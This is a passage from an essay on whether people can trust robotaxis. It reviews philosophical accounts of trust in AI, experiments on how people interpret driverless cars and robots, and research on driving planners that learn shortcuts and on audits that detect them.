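By the same reasoning, they cannot be untrustworthy either. Calling a robotaxi untrustworthy would be the same sort of mistake as giving a number a colour. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the document's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

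So the passenger relied on the car, as she relies on a lift. She can be frightened or annoyed, but if she feels betrayed, it should be by the company. Joanna Bryson gives a practical reason for saying "relied on" rather than "trusted". She expects malicious companies to escape liability by blaming characteristics of their software, such as its autonomy, and "the car chose the route" would be a convenient reply to a complaint about the restaurant. Jonathan Tallant sees the effort to promote trust in automated cars as marketing. Both warnings seem sound, but they concern how companies might exploit passengers' trust in a car, and don't show that passengers can't trust one.

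The argument depends on its first premise, which takes trust between people as the standard for all trust. Anyone persuaded by the climbing rope example will reject that premise. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, opposes both dismissing trust in machines and applying the full interpersonal notion to them. She points out that a faulty autonomous vehicle can kill, while a faulty thermostat only leaves a room uncomfortable. But high stakes alone don't explain the difference, because a bridge can also kill and nobody thinks it raises a special problem of trust. Her stronger point is that the vehicle weighs up situations and makes decisions. Someone who relies on a lift expects it to go to the floor they chose, whereas the passenger left the car to decide which streets to take and whether to stop for a dark shape. Ryan can answer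 that leaving decisions to a machine is still only a way of relying on it. His argument establishes that the car did not wrong the passenger, but not that reliability is all she could reasonably want from it.

### Trust in artefacts and in the people behind them

Zanotti and colleagues propose that trust in AI is a separate kind of trust that shares a core with trust in people. In both, reliability is necessary but not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable and unsure of the outcome. Trust in people also requires motives or obligations, while trust in AI systems also requires such things as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

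Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. In tests it often does as well as doctors or better, but some of these programs do significantly worse on dark skin. A robotaxi could have a similar fault if it detected some groups of pedestrians less well than others, and a good average record might hide it. The passenger could also ask whether the car told her why it had turned off and whether she could have made it stop. On this view, a car that drove perfectly but gave her no explanation and no way to stop it would be less worthy of trust.

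This gives people a vocabulary for faults other than crashes, but it is less clear that it describes trust. Zanotti and colleagues say that the added element works as a kind of guarantee, and give the example of Jessie, a colleague who holds a rickety ladder while you climb. Jessie might be careless, but she has an obligation not to let go on purpose. A car has no obligation to be transparent. People built in its transparency and can remove it in the next update, so any guarantee comes from them.

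Durán and Pozzi discuss two philosophers who trace trust in AI to trust in the people behind it. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor who lets a program answer a clinical question gives it some of her own authority and expects it to work as it should. Its makers have the duty to ensure that it does, and she trusts them through the program. Margit Sutrop holds that trust in AI is trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Both views face a difficulty, because makers can't always foresee what a learning system will do. Suppose the engineers did everything anyone could ask, and the car still braked for a shadow. The passenger was right to trust them, and they didn't let her down, but she would still want to know how well the car drives at night.

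In *Trust and resilient autonomous driving systems*, Adam Henschke looks beyond the car and its makers to the larger system of people, institutions and technology that cars belong to, including operators and regulators. He argues that this system needs a "superstructure of oversight" to be worthy of trust, and that its designers must plan for trust from the start. He also wants the system to be resilient, meaning that it can survive a tragedy and improve because of it, so that one terrible accident does not lead to a ban on all autonomous vehicles.

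The passenger should therefore ask whether the company recorded the hard stop, and whether anyone looked at it the next morning and, if a shadow was to blame, corrected the fault in every car. If so, the system could deserve her trust even though the car braked for no good reason. Airline passengers already trust a system like this. Few know how an aircraft works, but they expect investigators to find out why one crashed and airlines to act on the findings.

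However, resilience helps future passengers more than the one in the accident. It also depends on candour, and a company that withholds facts can lose its regulators' trust no matter how well its cars have performed. Spreading trust over a whole system also spreads blame, which makes it easier for each party to accuse another.

### Inspecting the workings or testing the results

Every one of these accounts, when applied to a robotaxi, needs the car to be reliable. Durán and Pozzi compare two ways of justifying the belief that an AI system is. (Durán helped to develop the second, so he has a stake in the comparison.)

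The first is transparency, which means seeing how the system reaches its outputs. Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms: knowing how the algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in one particular run, with its own hardware and input data. The passenger's question about the hard stop calls for the third. A method called Quantitative Input Influence can give one kind of answer by measuring how much each input contributed to a result. In one test, a program had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 are classified that way. The report showed that his marital status, relationship and education mattered most, more than his country of origin. A similar report on the robotaxi might show how much a patch of shadow had contributed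 to the braking.

One main objection is that the explanation usually comes from a second program, which may be mistaken or biased towards its owner's interests. A third program could check the second, but it would need checking too, so the chain has to end in something people can examine for themselves or something they take on faith. The other is that knowing how a program reached a result does not make the result right. A program may call a mole a melanoma because it is more than 6 millimetres across, even though the mole may be harmless.

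The second approach, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm's inner workings. Durán and Pozzi list three sources: the system's technical performance, including tests and error rates; the scientific knowledge and practice that went into it; and scrutiny by a wider community, like that given to a new drug before approval. For a robotaxi, these might be simulator and road trials, established safety engineering methods, and debate among outside researchers about the crash data.

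They concede that rare failures are a problem. If a generally reliable program wrongly classifies one cancer patient as healthy, it still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether doctors may go on using it as before. Another problem is that investigators seldom have all the relevant indicators, so they give too much weight to the few they have.

The definition is too lenient for driving. Under it, an algorithm is reliable if it consistently gives good results "more often than not". The invented car that fails at one dark junction in twenty would easily meet that standard. The required success rate has to rise with the harm a failure would do.

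Testers also have to decide which process they are testing. Driving in general, driving at night, and driving at night past shadows that look like obstacles may have different success rates, so whether the car counts as reliable depends on which one the testers pick. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Choosing well requires some knowledge of how the software groups situations.

A car's reports on its own decisions also need testing. If a report lists a shadow as the cause of a hard stop, engineers can edit the shadow out of the recorded scene, run the driving software again and see whether it still brakes. After enough such trials, they would know how far to trust the reports without needing to understand the program that writes them. Inspection and a long driving record can therefore complement each other. The record may be enough for common situations, while inspection is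 most useful for rare ones, where the record is thin.

### Who is answerable, and what evidence is needed

Some philosophers credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Durán and Pozzi explain that Georg Starke and colleagues argue for this using the example of the Berlin key, which its user can't take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps get people to lock the door, and in that weak sense it is an agent. But neither a key nor a car can apologise or pay damages, so somebody else has to answer for any harm the car causes, whether the passenger's attitude is called trust or reliance.

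Who is answerable depends on the cause. If a restaurant paid the company for her six minutes, the company's managers are. If the software mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the developers must explain why they thought it was good enough. If a sensor was cracked, it would be whoever maintains the fleet, and if nobody repaired a known fault, it might be the regulator as well as the company. These people remain answerable even if "the car decided to brake" is a good description of the cause.

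The evidence a passenger needs also depends on what she is trusting. Crash rates and test results help her judge whether she can rely on the car, but they are almost no evidence about whether the company would sell her time to advertisers. She could judge that better from the company's route logs, its advertising contracts, and how it behaved when honesty cost it money. If she is counting on a commitment, she has to know its terms. If she wants to read her book without thinking about the road, she needs reason to believe that watching it would add little to her safety and that somebody else is still checking the fleet.

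The evidence might show that a company's cars are reliable but that the company is dishonest, or the reverse. Its cars could have an excellent crash record while it lied to passengers about their routes, or it could be completely honest about cars that brake for shadows. A passenger who says in a survey that she trusts robotaxis may mean either the cars or the company.

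## Experiments on how people interpret a driverless car's behaviour

Danks claims that people will interpret a self-driving car roughly as they would a human driver, and that this interpretation will be wrong. Psychologists have good evidence for the first part. The second is harder to test, because the experimenter has to know what caused the machine's behaviour, and most experiments use pictures or animations that weren't produced by driving software.

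The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, give the example of people who go to the fridge because they want a beer and believe there is one inside. People can take this stance without believing that the thing has a mind, as when someone says that their car doesn't want to start today. Dennett contrasted it with the design stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour from what its makers built it to do, as most people do with a lift.

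Knowing a driver's goal may be enough to predict that she will arrive, as in Yudkowsky's example of a ride to the airport, but predicting a particular manoeuvre also requires knowing what she has noticed. A driver who wants to avoid pedestrians brakes only for those she has noticed, and observers guess which ones by imagining the view from her seat. Guessing this way may give badly wrong answers for a car with cameras and laser scanners all round it.

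### Agreement about intentions, disagreement about causes

Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, asked 49 people, mostly from a Swedish university campus, to judge eight things a car might do in town. Four involved giving way at a crossing, two took place in a car park, and two involved the car's battery charge. Participants saw each one as a still picture with a short caption. Twenty-six saw pictures with a driver at the wheel, and the other 23 saw pictures with the driver's seat empty. Everyone rated on a seven-point scale how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible each of seven causes was.

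The average ratings of intention were almost the same, 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without, and the average ratings of causes matched in nearly every case. But people judged bad behaviour more intentional when nobody was at the wheel (3.71 against 2.97). Perhaps they excused a driver's lapse as carelessness and didn't expect a computer to be careless.

But people agreed with one another much less about the driverless car. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement. A value near 1 means that another group of the same size would give the eight behaviours much the same average ratings, while a value near 0 means that the differences between raters are much larger than the differences between behaviours.

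| What people rated | Agreement with a driver | Agreement without |
|---|---|---|
| How intentional it was | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Cause: a conscious goal | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Cause: an action | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Cause: a disposition | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Cause: someone or something nearby | 0.64 | −0.10 |
| Cause: an uncontrollable event | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Cause: the outcome of an action | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cause: a temporary state | 0.20 | 0.37 |

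By the usual conventions 0.80 is still good agreement, but it describes the average of a whole group, and a pedestrian at the kerb is one person. The agreement r to expect between two single raters follows from the group figure R and the number of raters k:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R).

With 26 raters and R = 0.96, r is about 0.5. In the driverless group, R was 0.80 and the analysis appears to have included 22 raters, based on the reported degrees of freedom, so r is about 0.15. Two people watching the same driverless car may well disagree about whether its behaviour was intentional, even though a large group would give it much the same average rating as a human driver.

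The row about someone or something nearby matters most for trust, because a car's reasons include the features of the scene that cause its choice. People agreed moderately well on how far the surroundings explained a human driver's behaviour, but not at all on how far they explained the driverless car's. When people contradict one another about a cause, some of them must be wrong, so this disagreement is some evidence that people misread the car, even without any software to check their answers against.

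This evidence is weak, though. The margins of error are wide (−0.66 to 0.62 for the −0.10), and only 17 of the 23 people said they had noticed that the car was driverless. The question about dispositions also used the Swedish for "personality trait", and some people may have refused on principle to say that a car has one.

Studies of live encounters have produced similar but inconclusive results. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers in a merging experiment spent significantly longer looking at an automated car than at one with a human driver. The paper's interpretation is that they needed more time to understand the automated car. There were 11 collisions with the automated car and 3 between human drivers, a difference that could be due to chance.

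Novelty might also explain the longer looks. *On road and online studies to investigate beliefs and behaviors* describes a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, in which the driver hid in a car-seat costume. Pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met this car. Groups looked at it for longer than lone pedestrians did, but looked at a normal car for less time than lone pedestrians did, which seems more like curiosity than puzzlement. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), some cyclists who met a driverless vehicle felt safer because they found it predictable, while others were more cautious because they found it unpredictable.

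When a self-driving car stops because it is uncertain, the stop may be especially easy to misread. A pedestrian could think the car is letting her cross. Hannah Pelikan, who films people encountering self-driving vehicles, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that human interaction has no "time-out mode" and that stopping out of uncertainty can create new problems.

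### Explaining a car by its purpose

Gyevnar and colleagues let people explain a car's behaviour in their own words. They made 14 animated clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, in which a blue car did something that called for an explanation, such as slowing sharply to merge behind a lorry. Fifty-four people watched seven clips each. The researchers told half of them that the blue car was self-driving, and told the other half only that it was a car. For each clip, people described what the car did and then answered three questions:

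- Why did the car take these actions rather than others to reach its goal? (purpose)
- How did the scene influence the car to take them? (mechanism)
- What would have to change for the car to act differently? (contrast)

Participants were asked only to describe what the car did, but 38% of their answers included phrases that express purpose, such as "in order to" or "to let".

Another 382 people each rated 13 of the explanations for detail, completeness and how satisfying they were. Answers to the purpose and mechanism questions scored about equally, and slightly higher than answers to the contrast questions. Whichever question had prompted an explanation, raters scored it higher the more they thought it was about the car's goals or intentions. No other feature predicted their ratings as well. Explanations of the "self-driving car" scored about the same as explanations of the "car", and mentioned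 goals as much.

People therefore take the intentional stance towards a car whether or not they think a person is driving it. It is less clear from the experiment which explanations they like to hear, because only the 54 writers were given different labels for the car. The questionnaire for all 382 raters called it self-driving.

People can also like an explanation without learning from it. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether their explanations helped anyone predict the car. They report that in earlier research on much simpler programs, such as one that judged whether someone was over the drink-drive limit, contrastive explanations helped people predict the program more than mechanistic ones did. The same could be true of cars. A passenger who hears that her car braked to protect a child will expect it to protect children. If she hears that it would have swerved had the next lane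 been empty, she can expect it to swerve when that lane is empty. The explanation about the child is more satisfying, but only the one about the lane would correct her expectation if, as in Danks's example, the software treated a ball in the road as a mere obstacle.

People apparently treat a driverless car as something that can act badly, without supposing that it feels anything or has a mind like their own. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 people in the United States rated 26 things, from a rock to an adult human. They rated a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, which is a supervised system despite its name, about level with a chicken on planning and self-control, and near the bottom of the scale on the capacity for pain and pleasure. But they gave it 55 points out of 100 for moral agency, which combined how wrong it would be for the car to harm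 a person with how much responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. That score was about level with a chimpanzee's and higher than those of the other 13 AI systems.

### Learning what a machine can see

To show that people misread a machine, an experimenter needs to know the correct reading. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) therefore decided themselves what their machine would appear to see. They filmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, sitting behind two baskets while an experimenter put a ball in one, drew a curtain in front of the robot, silently moved the ball to the other basket, and asked where it was. The robot answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms viewers glanced at before the robot moved, which showed where they expected it to point and therefore what they thought it had seen.

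With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 predictions were for the basket where the ball had been at first, as they would be for a person who couldn't see through the cloth. With a clear shower curtain, only 6 of 10 were for the basket where the ball now was, which is little better than guessing. So viewers firmly assumed that the robot could not see what a person couldn't, but were unsure whether it could see everything a person could. (A version with noisy baskets was meant to test assumptions about hearing, but the paper is inconsistent about which basket would show that the robot had heard the ball move.)

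The robot then did the opposite of what a person would do. It pointed to the ball's new place every time when it was behind the blackout curtain, and kept pointing to the old place when it was behind the clear one. The 60 participants, in two groups, watched five trials, and their predictions improved.

| Trial | Predictions recorded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
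| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People began well below that because their assumption about what the robot could see misled them, but most dropped the assumption after a single demonstration. Accuracy then stopped improving, and nearly a third of predictions were still wrong on the last trial.

This partly answers Danks, who doubts that anyone can come to understand a self-driving car simply by watching it drive. Participants watched a machine with unfamiliar senses and got better at predicting it. But they may have learned less than it seems. A viewer who concluded that the robot sees through cloth would get the same score as one who concluded only that it always points to the ball, even though the second viewer wouldn't know why it does so. A trial with a wooden screen in place of the curtain might have distinguished the two viewers, but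 the experiment didn't include one.

Thellman and Ziemke also tried telling 32 new participants what the robot could do. These participants read a notice before each of three trials, for instance that the robot could see through things that people cannot. They got 63% of their predictions right, compared with 44% for 33 people who read no notice. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), but with only 74 predictions in total, the test could easily have missed a real benefit. With the blackout curtain, the notice clearly helped. The effect of being told about a limit may also wear off, as it did for the drivers who forgot what they had read in their adaptive cruise control manual about situations they never met.

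It is uncertain whether people would do as well with a car. Unlike a car, Pepper has a head and eyes, which encourage people to assume that it sees as they do. Thellman and Ziemke expect their results to hold for other robots, but say nobody knows yet whether they will.

### One constant difference and many rare ones

The robot was about as easy to learn as a strange machine can be. It differed from a person in only one way, which determined the outcome of every trial. It could do only two things, and viewers found out within seconds whether they were right. A car, by contrast, may differ from a human driver in many ways, most of which show only in unusual situations.

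Take two cars that each surprise a commuter on 2.5% of her trips, which is 12 or 13 times a year if she makes 500 trips. (These figures are invented.) In the first car every surprise has the same cause: the software brakes for the shadows of bridges. She is almost certain to meet it within a few months, and after that she can expect it. The surprises in the other car have 50 different causes, all equally common, so each turns up about once in 2,000 trips. The chance that she has still not met a particular one after a year is

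(1 − 1/2000)^500 ≈ 0.78.

About 39 of the 50 are still unknown to her at that point, so the next surprise is more than three times as likely to be new as to be one she has seen before. Both cars surprised her equally often in the first year, but she has learned nearly everything about one and little about the other.

The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that one encounter is enough to teach her the cause. Pepper's viewers knew where the ball was, but a commuter whose car brakes on a clear road has to choose between many possible causes, such as a shadow, a plastic bag or a wrong speed limit in the map, and she can't tell from what happens next which it was.

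Owners of partly automated cars describe much the same difficulty. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 of them in the United States, 12 of whom drove Teslas. The owners had learned some of their cars' limits well, mostly ones that recurred in a recognisable kind of place. One found at a construction site that his car would follow painted lines even where they ran under a concrete barrier, and he now takes over when he sees this. Another, whose car tried to stop at the crest of a hill, concluded that it couldn't see the road beyond.

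Their theories about what the car detects were less consistent. One owner said that his car had swerved to avoid a deer but would drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another said that his avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. One thought the system stopped working on busy streets because there was too much around it, while another, who had driven across Montana and North Dakota, thought it stopped working on empty roads because there was too little. Their cars and software differed, so the theories could all be true, but the owners had almost no way to check them.

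The drivers could not explain phantom braking, in which a car slows suddenly for no visible reason. One wondered whether the camera was picking up an optical illusion of a hole, and said he hadn't worked out "the latest bout". Perry and Ammari suggest that the bouts may follow software updates, but their only evidence is the driver's choice of words. Updates can certainly make an owner's knowledge out of date. One man's car used to jerk at the gravel road to his house, and he reported it repeatedly until an update fixed it. He was pleased, but what he had learned about how the car behaved on gravel no longer applied.

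The study cannot show how common any of this is, because it had only sixteen volunteers, recruited partly through social media and at charging stations. They had owned their cars for at least six months and sat behind the wheel, so they had more opportunity to learn than someone who takes a robotaxi twice a week. A robotaxi company has far more opportunity than either, because with 100,000 trips a day it would encounter each of the 50 causes about 50 times a day, and it has the recordings. So learning by watching is a much better answer to Danks for the company than for its passengers.

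### A name and a voice

People's beliefs about what a car can do also depend on how it is presented. In a 2014 experiment, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator (*The Mind in the Machine*). One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. A third had the same car, but it was named Iris and given a female identity, and a recorded human voice spoke nearly the same script.

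After about six minutes, people rated how humanlike the car's mind seemed, and Iris scored 7.30 out of 10 while the nameless car scored 5.86. The rating averaged four questions about how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen, and plan a route. Iris had no better sensors or software than the nameless car, so its name and voice had raised people's estimate of its abilities.

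Everyone then drove a second course, on which another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers measured the change in heart rate, and students judged from the videos how startled each person looked. The researchers combined these results with the earlier questionnaire into an overall trust score, which was about half a standard deviation higher for Iris than for the nameless car (d = 0.48).

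The two self-driving groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire alone (p = 0.14), but they differed by 0.68 standard deviations on heart rate and startle. Staying calm in a crash is a doubtful sign of trust, because people with the nameless car said they trusted it much more than the ordinary drivers trusted theirs, yet were no calmer when it crashed. A friendly voice might also soothe people without making them trust the car more.

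The experiment also changed the name, the gender and the voice together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Nor does it help much to learn, as Waytz and colleagues report, that the ratings of a humanlike mind statistically account for the rise in trust. A person who thinks that a car senses and anticipates well has already half said that she trusts it to drive. (General Motors paid for part of the research.)

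Still, any extra trust Iris gained was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because both cars drove equally well. It was not necessarily overtrust, since people may have trusted the nameless car too little, in which case the voice might have brought their trust closer to the right level. But the voice would also have raised trust in a car that deserved less.

People also blamed Iris less than the nameless car for the crash, on a score that covered the car, its engineers and the company. The other vehicle was plainly at fault, so the leniency was fair. No participant experienced a crash caused by the software, where a pleasant voice could have helped the company escape blame it deserved. Iris's name and voice did not make drivers look away from the road more, since both self-driving groups did so less than 3% of the time. Twelve minutes in a simulator is too short to tell whether that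 would last through months of commuting.

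## Driving software that acts correctly for the wrong reasons

Engineers who build a modern driving program often don't know what will cause it to brake, whereas the researchers who filmed the robot Pepper had decided the cause of each gesture themselves. Many of these driving programs are end-to-end planners, neural networks that turn sensor data into a driving path with few or no hand-written steps in between. They usually learn from recordings of people driving, and a planner can learn to copy a driver's path without responding to what made the driver choose it.

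### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human driving. For each moment, the recordings contain the car's sensor data, the path the driver took over the next few seconds, and usually the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The network outputs its own path, and a training program measures the gap between the two paths and adjusts the network slightly to shrink it. The program repeats this over the whole collection until the average gap stops falling.

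The recordings show what the driver did but not why, so any cue that helps predict the driver's path will reduce the gap between the predicted and recorded paths, even if it played no part in the driver's decision. A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not make it right. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut causal confusion. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, add that human paths also vary with driving style, time of day and small steering errors. Nothing in the scene explains these variations, but training still pushes the network to predict them from whatever is in view.

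### The pedestrian and the building

Suppose every recorded scene in which the driver slows contains a pedestrian at the kerb and a certain brick building, and the other scenes contain neither. One planner learns to slow for the pedestrian and another for the building. They behave identically in every recorded scene, so the recordings provide no basis for choosing between them during training.

Someone who watches one of these planners drive the same streets can't tell which it is. By Bayes' rule, her odds after an observation are

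new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the planner responds to the pedestrian, divided by its probability if the planner responds to the building. Both planners are certain to slow when both cues are present, so the ratio is 1. If she started out 70% sure that the car was responding to pedestrians, she will still be 70% sure after a thousand such scenes. She will have good evidence that the car slows on streets like these, but none about its reason.

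Removing one cue distinguishes the two planners. Real planners are not perfectly consistent, so suppose each slows with probability 0.95 when its cue is present and 0.05 when it is absent. If engineers edit the pedestrian out of a scene and the car still slows, that result is 19 times as likely (0.95/0.05) if the car responds to the building than if it responds to the pedestrian. The observer's confidence that the car responds to the building rises from 30% to 89%.

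She has also assumed that these are the only two possibilities. A planner might slow for either cue, or only when it detects both.

| What the planner slows for | Both present | Pedestrian only | Building only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | slows | slows | drives on |
| The building | slows | drives on | slows |
| Either one | slows | slows | slows |
| Only both together | slows | drives on | drives on |

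Two tests are needed to tell all four planners apart. The scene with only the pedestrian matters most for safety, because the second and fourth planners would fail to slow for her. The third would brake for a building, which would only annoy its passengers.

### Traces of the human driver's decision

When a network learns to drive from recordings of human drivers, the most useful shortcut is often a trace of what the driver has already decided. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will match the recordings almost perfectly. But when it drives by itself, it will fail to brake when it should, because the light comes on only after it has braked. It would drive better if it were trained with the dashboard covered,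 even though it would have less information.

The car is only an illustration. The experiments used simple simulated control tasks and Atari games, in which the researchers showed the network the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the network given this number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, but played worse.

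De Haan and colleagues cite results by Wang and others from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that did not. When the two planners drove by themselves, the one that received past positions covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions as the other.

Like the brake light, the car's current speed can give a network a shortcut. A driver who has noticed a pedestrian is usually slowing already, so a network that knows the car's speed and acceleration can keep slowing without detecting the pedestrian. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a standard test did little to discourage this. The test used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and was open-loop, meaning the software proposed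 a path for each recorded moment but the car never followed it.

Researchers gave a planner called VAD blank images in place of its camera views. It could no longer detect anything, but its error, the average distance between its paths and the human driver's, rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images intact and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. A small network with no cameras, which received only the car's motion and the navigation command, had an error of 0.35 metres. One reason is that 73.9% of the data consists of driving straight ahead.

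The blank images did more harm on other measures. The share of paths that hit another road user or object rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. VAD was therefore making some use of its cameras, even though the most popular measure barely changed when the images were blank.

Some newer tests score safety, progress and comfort instead of closeness to a human path, but they can still have this weakness. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. The data describe the road layout and roughly how busy the place tends to be, but not the traffic at that moment. On NAVSIM, a test that evaluates four seconds of driving from a recorded starting point, the planner scored 91.1 out of 100 without seeing the traffic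 and 93.7 with its cameras.

It managed this partly by driving more cautiously in places where heavy traffic was likely, which is close to slowing for the building. Its score fell from 61.0 to 34.7 in Bench2Drive, a longer simulated test, but it still completed all five routes on which another vehicle merges from a slip road, because it had learned to always slow before the merge. A passenger would have assumed it had seen the other vehicle.

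### Deleting one object at a time

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, offer a way to look for shortcuts in a finished planner without retraining it. Their audit works on one recorded moment at a time:

1. Run the planner and note the path it chooses.
2. Delete one detected object from the information the planner uses, run it again, and measure how much the path changes. This is the object's influence, scaled so that the most influential object in the scene scores 1.
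3. Estimate from 0 to 1 whether the object could physically affect the car, based on whether it is in or moving into the car's way, how soon they could collide, what kind of object it is, and how confident the planner is of having detected it.
4. Multiply the influence by one minus this physical relevance.

A high score means that the planner responds strongly to something that could not get in the vehicle's way. The score also rises if the object's influence varies with conditions such as weather, when the auditors have that information. The audit flags objects that score above 0.5, unless their physical relevance is 0.6 or more.

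The estimate of physical relevance is included because, as Guo and colleagues argue, statistics about the training data can't distinguish a cause from a cue that accompanies it everywhere. If the brick building appeared beside the pedestrian in every town and in all weather, it would look as dependable as the pedestrian.

They first tried the audit on 400 artificial scenes, using a mock planner they had programmed to brake for mailboxes. The influence and relevance figures below are averages from those scenes, and the last column gives the formula's result for those averages.

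| Object | Influence | Physical relevance | Influence × (1 − relevance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The audit found 89% of the planted shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were shortcuts. When the researchers flagged objects based only on their influence on the path, just 34% of the flagged objects were shortcuts, because pedestrians and vehicles that the software should respond to also change the path.

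They then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 moments from nuScenes with 4,016 detected objects. Deleting a physically relevant object changed the path by 4.6% on average, and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. Relevant objects had about 9.5 times as much influence, so the planner mostly responded to things that mattered. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each scene changed the path by 4.8% on average, about as much as deleting the average relevant object.

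That last comparison is between a maximum and an average. With about 50 objects in each scene, the largest of many small effects will be well above the typical one. The comparison shows that an irrelevant object can sometimes matter as much as a relevant one, but not that SparseDrive generally confuses the two. The audit also doesn't show whether any of these changes would have caused a crash, since the car never drove the altered paths. Because of the scaling in the second step, the most influential object on a nearly empty road scores 1 even if deleting it moves the path by a centimetre, so the audit may flag something harmless.

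The audit would miss the building because it covers only the road users and other objects that the planner detects individually, not buildings or the car's own speed. It can also miss a shortcut that relies a little on each of many objects.

Deleting objects one at a time can also miss what influences the planner that slows for either cue. If engineers delete the pedestrian, it still slows for the building, and vice versa, so neither seems to matter. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem with two vehicles at a junction and instead uses an empty scene as its reference.

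An object can be a good reason to slow down without being physically relevant. Once the ball in Danks's example has rolled onto the far pavement, it can't obstruct the car, but a planner would be right to slow down in case a child ran after it. The audit could flag the ball as a shortcut, so someone still has to judge whether the flagged objects were worth slowing for.

Engineers might hope to save time by reading the planner's attention weights, numbers inside the network that are often taken to show which objects it is using. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) questions this interpretation and checks the weights against the effect of removing each object in a simulator.

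### Aims that behaviour does not reveal

Deletion tests can show which features of a scene affect a car's choice, but the car's goals are harder to establish. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine an agent's goals, even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. They were studying how a machine might infer what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

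They describe behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function R says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p turns those values into behaviour π:

π = p(R).

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

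For example, one car might value pedestrians' safety and always choose the action that best protects them. Another might have the opposite values and always choose the action that serves those values worst. The two reversals cancel, so both cars stop for pedestrians in every scene anyone could devise. Removing the building, or anything else, from the scene would not tell them apart.

The second explanation is barely more complex than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. By the same measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the agent values nothing and just does what it does. People prefer the sensible explanation because they already have assumptions about what agents tend to want and how well they reason,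 and those assumptions can't come from the behaviour alone.

Two cars that would act alike in every possible scene are equally safe for a passenger, even if they act for different reasons. Engineers also have evidence beyond the car's behaviour, since they chose the training method and can examine the network. A planner that only imitates drivers may not contain a separate set of aims. Not knowing a car's reasons becomes dangerous when somebody changes its planner but keeps its values, or the reverse. Suppose a car's values favour hitting people, but it drives safely because its planner doesn't choose the best action for those values. If engineers gave it a planner that did, it would start driving at people.

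### Tests in which the car's actions change what follows

A planner that slows for the pedestrian and one that slows for the building behave differently in some scenes, so testers can tell them apart by creating those scenes. Testers can also run a closed-loop test, in which the software drives and its actions determine what it encounters next. This would expose a car that brakes only when its brake light is on, because there is no human driver to turn the light on.

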